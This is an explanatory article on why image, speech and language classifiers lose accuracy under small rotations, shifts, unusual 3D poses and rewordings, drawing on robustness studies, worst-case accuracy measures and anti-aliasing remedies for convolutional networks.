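# Why neural networks fail on rotated images, unfamiliar accents and reworded text

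## What does it mean for a classifier to be brittle?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as a photograph to "school bus", a stretch of sound to a word, or a product review to "positive". Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled examples rather than from a programmer. Many match or beat people on standard tests, but many also lose a great deal of accuracy when the input changes in a way that people handle easily and that leaves the right answer the same, such as a slight tilt of the camera, a speaker from another region, or a reworded question. Researchers call this brittleness. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) used the word for image classifiers whose accuracy fell by up to 30% under small random rotations and shifts.

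### From input to features to label

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function such as setting negative sums to zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Near the end, the image has become a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features. The whole list is the network's representation of the image. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) write the representation as a function φ that maps an image x to a vector φ(x). A last step turns the features into one score per category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label.

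Training sets a network's weights by running labelled examples through it, computing a loss (a number that grows as the answers get worse) and adjusting every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody specifies which features the network should learn, so it can learn any feature that lowers the loss on the training data.

Developers normally test a trained classifier on held-out data, a random part of the same collection that they kept out of training. A good held-out score rules out mere memorising, but it doesn't show which features the classifier used. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks*. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so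 the network could separate the classes by shape, position or the number of white pixels. All three rules work equally well on held-out pictures, which have the same regularities. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places.

In this example, position is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Shortcuts are common in real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and the hospital helped predict the label because some hospitals see more pneumonia than others.

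A classifier's accuracy can fall even on a new test set that closely copies the original. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and for the smaller CIFAR-10, both built by closely following the original collection procedures. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, which the paper attributes to slightly harder images. People seem not to find the new images harder. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which human accuracy was similar on the old and new ImageNet sets. The ranking of the models barely changed, so the old scores were still useful for comparing models, even though they overestimated how well the models would do on new photographs.

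Speech recognisers and language models have the same structure. A speech recogniser turns a sound wave into a sequence of words. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for each possible next token, so every step of its answer is a classification over its vocabulary. Both compute features layer by layer and get their weights from examples, so they can learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues mention a reading-comprehension system that correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in a certain Super Bowl, but answered "Jeff Dean" after researchers added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback with that name.

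AI safety researchers took up the problem early, mainly because such errors can go unnoticed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, treats it as distribution shift, in which a model trained on data from one distribution has to work on data from another, for which few or no labels exist. Some of the researchers had seen speech systems trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. A doctor may never review a wrong diagnosis that comes with high confidence. A safety check that relies on a trained model, such as one that judges whether a robot's route is clear, can fail without warning. The agenda therefore calls for models that often do well on the new data and can detect when they are doing badly. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) still listed robustness as one of its four research problems.

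### Average and worst-case accuracy

Suppose a tester makes k versions of each of n images, one for every transformation in an allowed set. Let c(i, t) be 1 if the classifier labels version t of image i correctly, and 0 if it does not. Then:

average accuracy = (1 / nk) × Σᵢ Σₜ c(i, t)

worst-case accuracy = (1 / n) × Σᵢ minₜ c(i, t)

The minimum in the second formula is 1 only if the classifier gets every version of that image right. If a classifier is tested on ten images at five angles each and gets four of the images wrong at one angle each, it is right in 46 of 50 trials, so its average accuracy is 92%. It gets only six images right at all five angles, so its worst-case accuracy is 60%.

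The gap between average and worst-case accuracy depends on how the failures are spread. If all four had been on a single image, the average would still be 92% and the worst case would be 90%. Worst-case accuracy also uses the worst angle for each image separately. If the four failures fall at four different angles, no single angle scores below 90%, and a tester who checked one angle at a time would see little wrong. Adding more versions of each image can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which versions were tested. Engstrom and colleagues combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, which makes 775 versions of every image.

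Stability is a related measure, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) define in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* as the probability that a small perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged, whether or not the prediction was right. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, so stability should be reported alongside accuracy.

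Current language models show a similar gap on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on families of four closely related prompts, each family starting from a question that at least one model had got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly. Four independent tries at 97% would all succeed about 89% of the time, so errors that occur independently across prompts are enough to explain most of that drop.

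Speech needs a different score, because a transcript can be partly right. Word error rate (WER) compares the recogniser's output with a correct transcript of N words and counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a speaker says "please turn off the kitchen lights before you go out" and the recogniser returns "please turn off the chicken lights before go out now", it has substituted "chicken" for "kitchen", deleted "you" and inserted "now". Three errors in ten words give a word error rate (WER) of 30%. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if there are enough insertions. WER counts every error equally, although here "chicken" spoils the command and the missing "you" does no harm.

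### Invariance and equivariance

A classifier that gives a photograph the same label at every angle is invariant to rotation: the output stays the same when the input is transformed. Its internal features may still change. Lenc and Vedaldi call a representation φ equivariant to a transformation g if there is a map M, the same for every image, such that

φ(g(x)) ≈ M(φ(x))

In other words, the features of the original image determine the features of the transformed one. Invariance is the special case in which M changes nothing. The layers of a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, are a familiar example of equivariance. Each layer slides the same small filters across the whole picture, so when the picture moves left, the map of filter responses also moves left, apart from border and sampling effects. A network can have equivariant features in the middle and an invariant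 label at the end.

Fully invariant features are wrong for some tasks. For example, a program that detects a photograph's orientation might have to classify its rotation as 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. If the features φ(x) are fully invariant to rotation, they are identical for all four versions of the photograph, so any later step that uses only φ(x) must give all four the same answer. That answer is right for exactly one version, which makes the accuracy 25%, the same as guessing.

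Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured a partial version of this loss. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels by making the features of two altered copies of one picture alike and the features of different pictures unlike. They then froze the features and trained a simple classifier on them to identify each picture's rotation. Its accuracy was 61.1%, but fell to 43.3% when the altered copies in the network's training also differed in rotation. This was still well above guessing, so some of the information had survived. Object recognition accuracy also fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

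Other training methods do the opposite and make the features keep information about how an image was transformed. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018) does this by training a network to name which of the four rotations was applied. Wang, Quercia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation*, split the feature vector in two. They train one part to be invariant and the other to hold enough information for small decoders to rebuild the picture at intermediate stages of a transformation, such as at 10 and 20 degrees of a 30-degree turn.

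Whether a classifier is brittle also depends on the task. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a digit reader that changes its answer from 6 to 9 is working properly.

### Small to the eye, large in pixels

To search for damaging changes, researchers need a rule for which changes count as small. Most early work measured the distance between two images by a pixel norm. With xⱼ and x′ⱼ as the values of pixel j in the two images,

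‖x − x′‖ₚ = (Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

For p = 2, the norm is ordinary straight-line distance, with each pixel as one dimension. As p grows towards infinity, it becomes the largest change at any single pixel. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The change usually counts as slight if its norm stays below a small budget. For example, Taori and colleagues used budgets of 0.5 and 2 brightness levels out of 255 for the largest change at a pixel.

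Engstrom and colleagues point out that although two images close in pixel norm look alike, two images that look alike can be far apart in that norm. Rotating an image moves its content across the pixel grid. In an image 224 pixels wide, a five-degree turn moves a point at the middle of the right-hand edge about ten pixels. Wherever a dark outline lands on what was bright sky, the pixel changes by most of its range, perhaps 200 levels, while the budget allows only two. A defence that covers every change within the budget therefore gives no guarantee against a slight tilt of the camera.

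Any type of perturbation can be random or adversarial. A tester draws a random rotation without regard to the model, while a tester or attacker selects an adversarial rotation because the model fails on it. An exhaustive search over angles and shifts can find an adversarial example using only the model's answers, without knowledge of its internals. Random tests estimate how often ordinary variation causes errors, while adversarial tests check whether any perturbation in the allowed set causes one. This matters when somebody has a motive to find an error or when a single failure would have serious consequences.

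### Synthetic and natural shifts

Researchers create a synthetic shift by altering existing pictures, for example with rotation, noise or blur. The best-known collection of such pictures is ImageNet-C, for which Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, including simulated fog, motion blur and heavy JPEG compression, at five strengths each. Taori and colleagues define a natural shift as one that involves only unmodified data, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object. In speech, the equivalent is recordings of new speakers.

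Synthetic shifts are easy to produce, and the tester knows exactly what changed and can compare each altered image with its original. Natural shifts are closer to what a deployed system meets, but lighting, camera, background and choice of object all change together. Most new photographs also have no matching original, so there is no set of versions of the same image on which to measure worst-case accuracy. Video is a partial exception because neighbouring frames look nearly identical to a person, and Taori and colleagues include tests that score each model on its worst frame in a short stretch. Natural data can also be adversarial. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs chosen because a standard network had misclassified them. To compare models across such tests, Taori and colleagues use effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond the level predicted from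 its standard accuracy.

### Training on altered copies

Data augmentation is the simplest remedy. At each step of training, it makes a random change to the example, such as cropping, mirroring or rotating it, and keeps the original label. The network learns to do well on average over these changes, but an angle at which it still fails has little effect on that average.

Adversarial training instead trains the model on the altered copies it currently handles worst. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that gives the highest loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower that loss. For small pixel changes, the search can follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Engstrom and colleagues found that following the gradient did not reliably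 lead to the worst rotation, so they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. Training took about six times as long as a result.

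## How much do small rotations hurt image classifiers?

In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on rotated and shifted copies of photographs. The classifier labelled 76% of the original photographs correctly, but it labelled every copy correctly for only 31% of the photographs. The copies were rotated by at most 30 degrees and shifted by at most about a tenth of the image size in each direction.

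They credit *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) with first noticing the problem. Fawzi and Frossard searched for the smallest combination of shift, rotation and scaling that changes a classifier's answer on a given image. They measured the size of a transformation by adding up the change in the picture along the way from the original to the altered version, because plain pixel distance stops growing once a thin shape no longer overlaps its old position. Ordinary convolutional networks changed their answers under slight combinations of the three transformations. Training data made a large difference. On handwritten digits, a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) trained on altered copies was more invariant than convolutional networks trained without them.

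### The rotation-and-shift experiment

Engstrom and colleagues used three collections of images: MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, CIFAR-10, with small colour pictures 32 pixels wide, and ImageNet, with photographs scaled to 299 pixels. Their transformation turns the image by an angle θ around its centre and then shifts it by δu pixels horizontally and δv pixels vertically. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

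u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The new positions rarely fall on the pixel grid, so the program computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest pixels in the original image. It fills the empty corners with black. The angle could be up to 30 degrees either way, and the shift up to 3 pixels on the small images and 24 on ImageNet. These limits are small enough that a rotated 6 is still recognizable as a 6.

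The researchers looked for damaging values of θ, δu and δv in three ways. The gradient attack starts from a random transformation and takes 200 small steps along the gradient of the loss, which requires access to the network's internals. The worst-of-10 attack tries ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. The grid search tries all 775 combinations of angle and shift. The table gives the standard networks' accuracy under each attack and under a single random transformation.

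| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient attack | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 transformations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Rotation reduced accuracy more than shifting did. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 45% under a grid of rotations alone and to 60% under a grid of shifts alone. Combining them was especially harmful on MNIST, where accuracy was 71% with rotations alone, 90% with shifts alone and 26% with both. Many digits were therefore misclassified only when they were both rotated and shifted. Most images were misclassified in only a few of their 775 versions, but a sizeable minority were misclassified in a fifth or more.

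The gradient attack did surprisingly badly, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet about as much as one random transformation. The same method works well for small pixel changes, where it can adjust every pixel separately and different starting points tend to lead to similarly high losses. For rotations and shifts, it can vary only three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against these, the surface had many low peaks. A search that only goes uphill stops at a nearby peak, often at a transformation that the network still labels correctly. On MNIST the surface had fewer peaks but wide flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction. The harmful angles were also scattered, so a network might misclassify a photograph at 8 degrees, classify it correctly at 12 and misclassify it again at 20.

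The gradient attack gives a worst-case accuracy of 63% on ImageNet, at least twice the true figure. The grid search also gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because its shifts on ImageNet are 12 pixels apart and a shift of a single pixel can change the predicted label.

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) found the same weakness of gradient search in a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway. A network locates the runway's four corners, and a geometric solver uses them to calculate the camera's position. Gradient search over the aircraft's roll angle did no better than trying angles at random. A method that repeatedly divides the range of angles and concentrates on the parts that could still contain the worst angle found more failures at every range tested.

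### Is cropping to blame?

Rotating a picture inside a fixed frame cuts off its corners, so the networks might have failed because they lost part of the object. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that no transformation pushed anything out of the frame, and trained new networks on these padded images. Accuracy on the grid was still only 6.6% for CIFAR-10 and 15.4% for ImageNet. Black corners don't explain the failures either, because the standard CIFAR-10 network scored only 5.4% when the researchers filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture.

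The border did matter for networks trained on rotated images. One trained with black borders scored 60% on a CIFAR-10 grid with black borders but 41% on a grid with mirrored ones. Some of its robustness therefore depended on the black borders, an incidental detail of its training images.

### Training and voting

Engstrom and colleagues compared data augmentation, using random rotations and shifts from the same range, with worst-of-10 training, their form of adversarial training. They also tried voting, described below. These are the accuracies on the full grid:

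| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3% | 31% |
| Data augmentation | 96% | 59% | 33% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97% | 69% | 53% |
| Worst-of-10 training and voting (best result) | 98% | 82% | 56% |

Augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST but added only 1.5 points on ImageNet, or 2.4 points when the training rotations and shifts covered a wider range than those in the test. This is probably because average accuracy can become almost perfect on simple digits. The augmented MNIST network labelled 99.4% of randomly transformed digits correctly, which left few errors for the grid search to find. The augmented ImageNet network labelled only 68.6% of randomly transformed images correctly.

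The augmented ImageNet network's accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell, from 76% to 66%. But it was modestly more robust, as it still labelled half of the photographs it got right when unaltered correctly under every transformation in the grid, against 41% for the standard network. Worst-of-10 training kept accuracy on unaltered photographs at 76%.

Voting needs no new training. The program makes several random versions of the incoming image, turned by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and outputs the label that the network gives most often. This can help because an attacker may have found one bad angle while most angles near it are harmless, but it works only if the network handles ordinary rotations well. For networks without special training, voting raised grid accuracy from 31% to 40% on ImageNet but lowered it from 26% to 19% on MNIST. It also lowered the standard CIFAR-10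 network's accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points, because voting replaces an upright picture with rotated ones that this network often gets wrong.

Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection against rotation. On the grid, an MNIST network trained this way scored 1.2%, far below the standard network's 26%. The CIFAR-10 version scored 6%, slightly above the standard 3%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 80%. Combining pixel changes with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

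### Later classifiers

Larger networks have since done better, though all still lose accuracy. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) tested 18 ImageNet classifiers with a worst-case search over rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and size changes of up to 10%. The best was a large version of BEiT, a vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another). Its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 65.6%. Within a family, the larger version usually lost less. Accuracy on unaltered images was a poor predictor of accuracy on altered ones. A standard vision transformer scored higher than ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on unaltered images (81.4% against 78.4%), but much lower under the search (41.2% against 54.0%).

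*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent study that turned ImageNet photographs by random angles instead of the worst one. The angles were multiples of 45 degrees, much larger than in the tests above. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 49.0% for ResNet-50, from 79.4% to 58.8% for a vision transformer, and from 77.1% to 67.0% for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. All three designs date from 2021 or earlier, so these figures describe widely used classifiers and not the strongest current ones.

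To measure how much of the loss came from cropping, the same researchers turned each image back to its original angle before classifying it. The corners were still missing, but ResNet-50's accuracy recovered to 70.8% and the vision transformer's to 77.4%. Cropping therefore lowered accuracy by only two or three points, and the orientation itself caused most of the loss.

In practice the angle of rotation is unknown, so Singhal and colleagues estimate it. Their program rotates the image to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and uses CLIP and an image-generating model to score how typical each version looks. It then passes the most typical version to the classifier. This raised the vision transformer's accuracy on rotated photographs from 58.8% to 71.2%. On upright photographs it lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 72.7%, because the program sometimes turned a picture that was already the right way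 up. The method also takes far more computation than classifying the image directly.

### Objects turned in three dimensions

Rotating a photograph only moves its content within the picture, but a real object can also turn away from the camera, which hides some of its parts and exposes others. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found around roads, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light, in thousands of random poses each. They gave the images to Inception-v3, then a leading classifier. It labelled 83% of ordinary views correctly, but for the median object it was right in only 3.09% of the random poses. *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles* (Kunz, 2019) lists bobsled, punching bag and parachute among the wrong labels for vehicles.

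The 3% figure reflects more than rotation, because the random poses also varied the object's position and its distance from the camera. The correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera. In a second test, which isolates rotation better, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network labelled correctly and changed one setting at a time. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis.

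They also added the difficult poses to the training data of another network, AlexNet. Its median error rate on new random poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. For seven other objects from the same categories, such as a different bus or truck, it was still 89.2%. The network had mostly learned to recognise the particular 3D models used in training.

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) repeated the test with 38 newer networks. They turned 17 objects around one axis at a time and kept their size fixed. Accuracy was on average 29.5 points lower than on views within 10 degrees of upright. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, had trained on 300 million images and lost 14.5 points, while the worst lost 45.5. Even the best network mistook a tank turned by 90 degrees for a shield and labeled a bicycle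 a unicycle in many poses.

The networks did worst when the object was rotated about 90 degrees out of the image plane. Some of them, including the best one, had been trained on rotated images. These did very well when the whole image was rotated, less well when only the object was rotated against an upright background, and worst when the object was rotated out of the plane.

Combined changes did more harm than single ones. When Abbas and Deny turned the objects around all three axes and also changed their size, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, accuracy under both changes was close to the accuracy under rotation alone multiplied by the accuracy under size changes alone. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time under rotation and 70% under size changes would be right about 56% of the time under both. This helps explain the very low scores in the 2018 experiment,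 which varied everything at once.

### How people do on the same task

Some of these views might puzzle a person too. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this with 24 people and five image classifiers in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. Each trial offered two labels for a rendered object, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Half of the people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed immediately by flickering noise. All of them then repeated the task with no time limit and took about two seconds per image.

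| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With enough time, people recognised objects in unusual poses as accurately as in usual ones. The classifiers' 67% is a weaker result than it seems, because a viewer who recognised a third of the objects and guessed the rest would get the same score.

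The headline figures exaggerate the gap between the networks and people. The researchers picked 45 of the 96 unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong, and they used its wrong answer as the second label. The gap remained on the other 51 poses, where the five classifiers averaged 80% and people were still close to 100%. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general model that takes both images and text, scored 97.7% on the full set of unusual poses, so the gap is not a fixed limit of machine vision.

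When people saw an image for 40 milliseconds, they scored about as low as the classifiers but made mistakes on different images. All five classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people identified it correctly. Ollikka and colleagues suggest several reasons why people need more time. Signals in the visual system travel mainly forward for roughly the first 80 milliseconds, before feedback between brain areas begins. The noise may interrupt that feedback. People may also need time to gather more evidence or to move their eyes across the object. The five classifiers make a single forward pass through their layers, so more viewing time would not help them.

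### Everyday risk

Small rotations and shifts also cause errors when they are chosen at random. A single random turn and shift lowered the accuracy of the standard networks of Engstrom and colleagues by 5 percentage points on MNIST, 13 on ImageNet and 32 on CIFAR-10. These figures may be a better guide to ordinary use than a worst-case test that rejects a photograph for one error in 775 versions, since nobody taking a photograph searches for the angle at which a classifier fails. The risk of an error grows with repeated tries. Over ten random tries per photograph, the ImageNet network failed at least once on about 52% of photographs, compared with 24% for a single unaltered view. A camera on a moving robot gets many such tries, although the robot's software can also combine its answers over several frames.

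Random tests can also overstate the risk. In this one, a tilt of 30 degrees was as likely as a tilt of 2, but most people hold a camera nearly level. Abbas and Deny also tested their networks on frames from videos workers filmed while walking around real objects, which show many viewpoints but no upside-down objects. Accuracy was only 5.2 points lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, and four networks trained on very large datasets did about equally well on both.

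Large tilts are routine for some cameras, such as those on aircraft. Theau and Ducoffe associate rolls of up to 5 degrees with crosswinds and light turbulence, and rolls of 10 to 15 degrees with heavy turbulence and tight approaches. A roll doesn't change the aircraft's position, so the landing system should give the same position at every angle. They counted an error of more than 1,000 metres, or a missed runway, as a failure. For images taken within about 2,600 metres of the runway, a search over rolls of up to roughly 15 degrees found a failure in more than 90% of cases. At longer distances, this took rolls of about 30 degrees. They tested a research model, not a certified product, on 100 images, and these are again worst-case figures. But an aircraft that rolls to 15 degrees passes through all the smaller angles, so it can reach one that causes a failure without any search.

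## Why can a shift of one pixel change the answer?

A shift of one pixel can change a convolutional network's answer because almost every such network shrinks its feature maps along the way, usually by keeping only every second value. If the layers contained only convolutions and simple functions of single values, the filter responses would move along with the picture. Many networks then average each feature over the whole picture, a step called global average pooling, which discards position. Without the shrinking, this average would be the same wherever the object stood, apart from effects at the picture's edges.

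### Keeping every second value

Shrinking, or subsampling, saves memory and lets later filters cover larger parts of the picture. One common method is max-pooling of width 2 and stride 2, which takes the larger value of each pair and then moves on two places. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, works through a row of eight values:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

The pairs are (0,0), (1,1), (0,0) and (1,1), so the output is 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves one place to the left and the first value wraps around to the end, the row becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. The average rises from 0.5 to 1, so global average pooling doesn't remove the difference.

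Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps to find which one causes the problem. The first step takes the maximum of every overlapping pair of neighbours and gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This step is equivariant to shifts. The second step keeps every second value, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1 if it starts at the first place and 1, 1, 1, 1 if it starts at the second. Shifting the input by one place switches the output between these two results.

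The sampling theorem, a basic result of signal processing, explains the damage. Evenly spaced samples determine a signal only if their rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. A network that keeps every second value therefore distorts patterns that repeat in fewer than four places. The row 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 has an average of 0.75, and part of its variation is such a pattern, alternating between −0.25 and +0.25 from each place to the next. Sampling every second place keeps only the −0.25s or only the +0.25s, so the alternation turns into a constant error and the average becomes 0.5 or 1, depending on which places are kept. This distortion, which comes from sampling a signal too coarsely for the detail it contains, is called aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards.

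Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, show that subsampling is harmless when the theorem's condition holds. In that case, the samples r(xᵢ) determine the feature map r at every position x through a fixed interpolation curve B:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Adding up both sides over all positions gives

Σₓ r(x) = K × Σᵢ r(xᵢ), where K = Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) is the same for every sample

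The left side stays the same when the picture moves, so the sum of the samples does too. Modern networks don't meet the condition, and they subsample several times. In InceptionResNetV2, which Azulay and Weiss tested, the subsampling steps multiply to a factor of 60. Only shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels in both directions, or one shift in 3,600, are certain to leave its features intact.

### How often the label changes

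Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on six pretrained convolutional networks, using 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and four kinds of one-pixel change. In the first, they cut a random square out of the photograph, as developers do in training, and moved the square by one pixel diagonally. In the second, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black canvas 224 pixels wide and moved it by one pixel. In the third, they replaced the black with a smooth continuation of the picture. In the fourth, they enlarged the small picture by one pixel instead of moving it.

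The label changed in up to about 30% of cases. Unlike an adversarial test, this one didn't search for a harmful shift. But the highest rates came from the shrunken pictures, which don't look like the training data. With the moved square, the label changed in 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the network. Near-ties between two labels don't explain all the changes. For one ResNet-50 on a black canvas, the probability of the original top label moved by 9 percentage points on average.

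To find where in the network the problem arises, they trained small classifiers on the features of intermediate layers. After the early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. They also trained a network without any subsampling on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Shifts never changed its answer, and it was about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling, roughly 80%. Removing subsampling takes too much computation for larger pictures. Zhang estimates that doing so in one common design would multiply the computation in successive blocks of layers by 4, 16, 64 and 256.

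### Centred photographs

A network could still learn invariance from its training data, since random cropping shows it the same object in slightly different places. Azulay and Weiss argue that it learns invariance only for pictures like those it trained on. The loss doesn't reward invariance on other pictures, and photographers don't place objects at random. Almost all of ImageNet's photos of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the middle.

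They tested this by scoring how typical each photograph was, measured by how closely its features matched those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. They then moved the cropping square by one pixel. The label almost never changed for the most typical photographs, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. Size had a similar effect. The label changed about 10% of the time when the picture was placed on the canvas at close to the usual size, compared with about 30% for the modern networks when the picture was 100 pixels wide.

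Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, found the same limit with upside-down images. They trained a network on randomly shifted CIFAR-10 images, and its label stayed the same after a shift for 97.8% of upright test images but only 84.9% of upside-down ones. A general rule about shifts would work equally well on upside-down images, so the network had not learned one. Subsampling therefore removes the shift invariance that convolution would provide, and training restores it only for familiar kinds of images.

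### Blurring first, or choosing the grid

The standard remedy for aliasing in signal processing is to blur the signal before sampling it. Zhang inserts a small blur between the two steps of max-pooling. In the example, the blur averages each value with its two neighbours, counting the value itself twice. This turns 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. Keeping every second value now gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The two results still differ, but they have the same average.

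On ImageNet, this raised the share of cases in which ResNet-50 gave two shifted crops of a photograph the same label from 89.2% to 91.3%. Doubling the number of layers raised it only to 89.8%. The change also reduced the average error on corrupted photographs from 60.6% to 58.1% and raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information. The blur has no weights to train, and adding it and the denser max-pooling to a smaller network increased running time by at most 12%. When Zhang made the blur trainable, accuracy held but stability under shifts fell, from 98.4% to 97.3% with one filter on CIFAR-10, so ordinary training evidently does little to preserve the blur.

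A gain of two points leaves most of the problem unsolved. Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks on shrunken pictures and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the simple functions between the layers, which can bring back the fine detail that the blur removed. In their example, blurring and sampling a row of zeros with a single 1 gives 0, 4, 4, 0 when the 1 is in one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 when it is in the next. Both rows add up to 8, but after a threshold sets every value below 5 to zero, the totals are 0 and 6.

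Chaman and Dokmanić avoid the problem by changing which values the network keeps. A row has two possible sampling grids, the odd places and the even places, and a picture has four. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, squares the values on each grid, adds them up and keeps the grid with the highest total. In Zhang's example the two grids hold 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, with totals of 2 and 4. A one-pixel shift swaps the grids' positions but leaves their values the same, so the method keeps 1, 1, 1, 1 either way. Later layers then receive the same values, perhaps moved along, and these still match after a threshold is applied.

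This makes the network exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, even before training. In a cyclic shift, pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite one. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the share of photographs that kept their label under a random cyclic shift rose from 80.4% to 100%, and accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%.

### New content at the border

When a camera turns slightly, a column of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new column, not the old one, enters on the other. The exact guarantee requires the shifted picture to contain the same values as the original, so it doesn't hold for a real shift.

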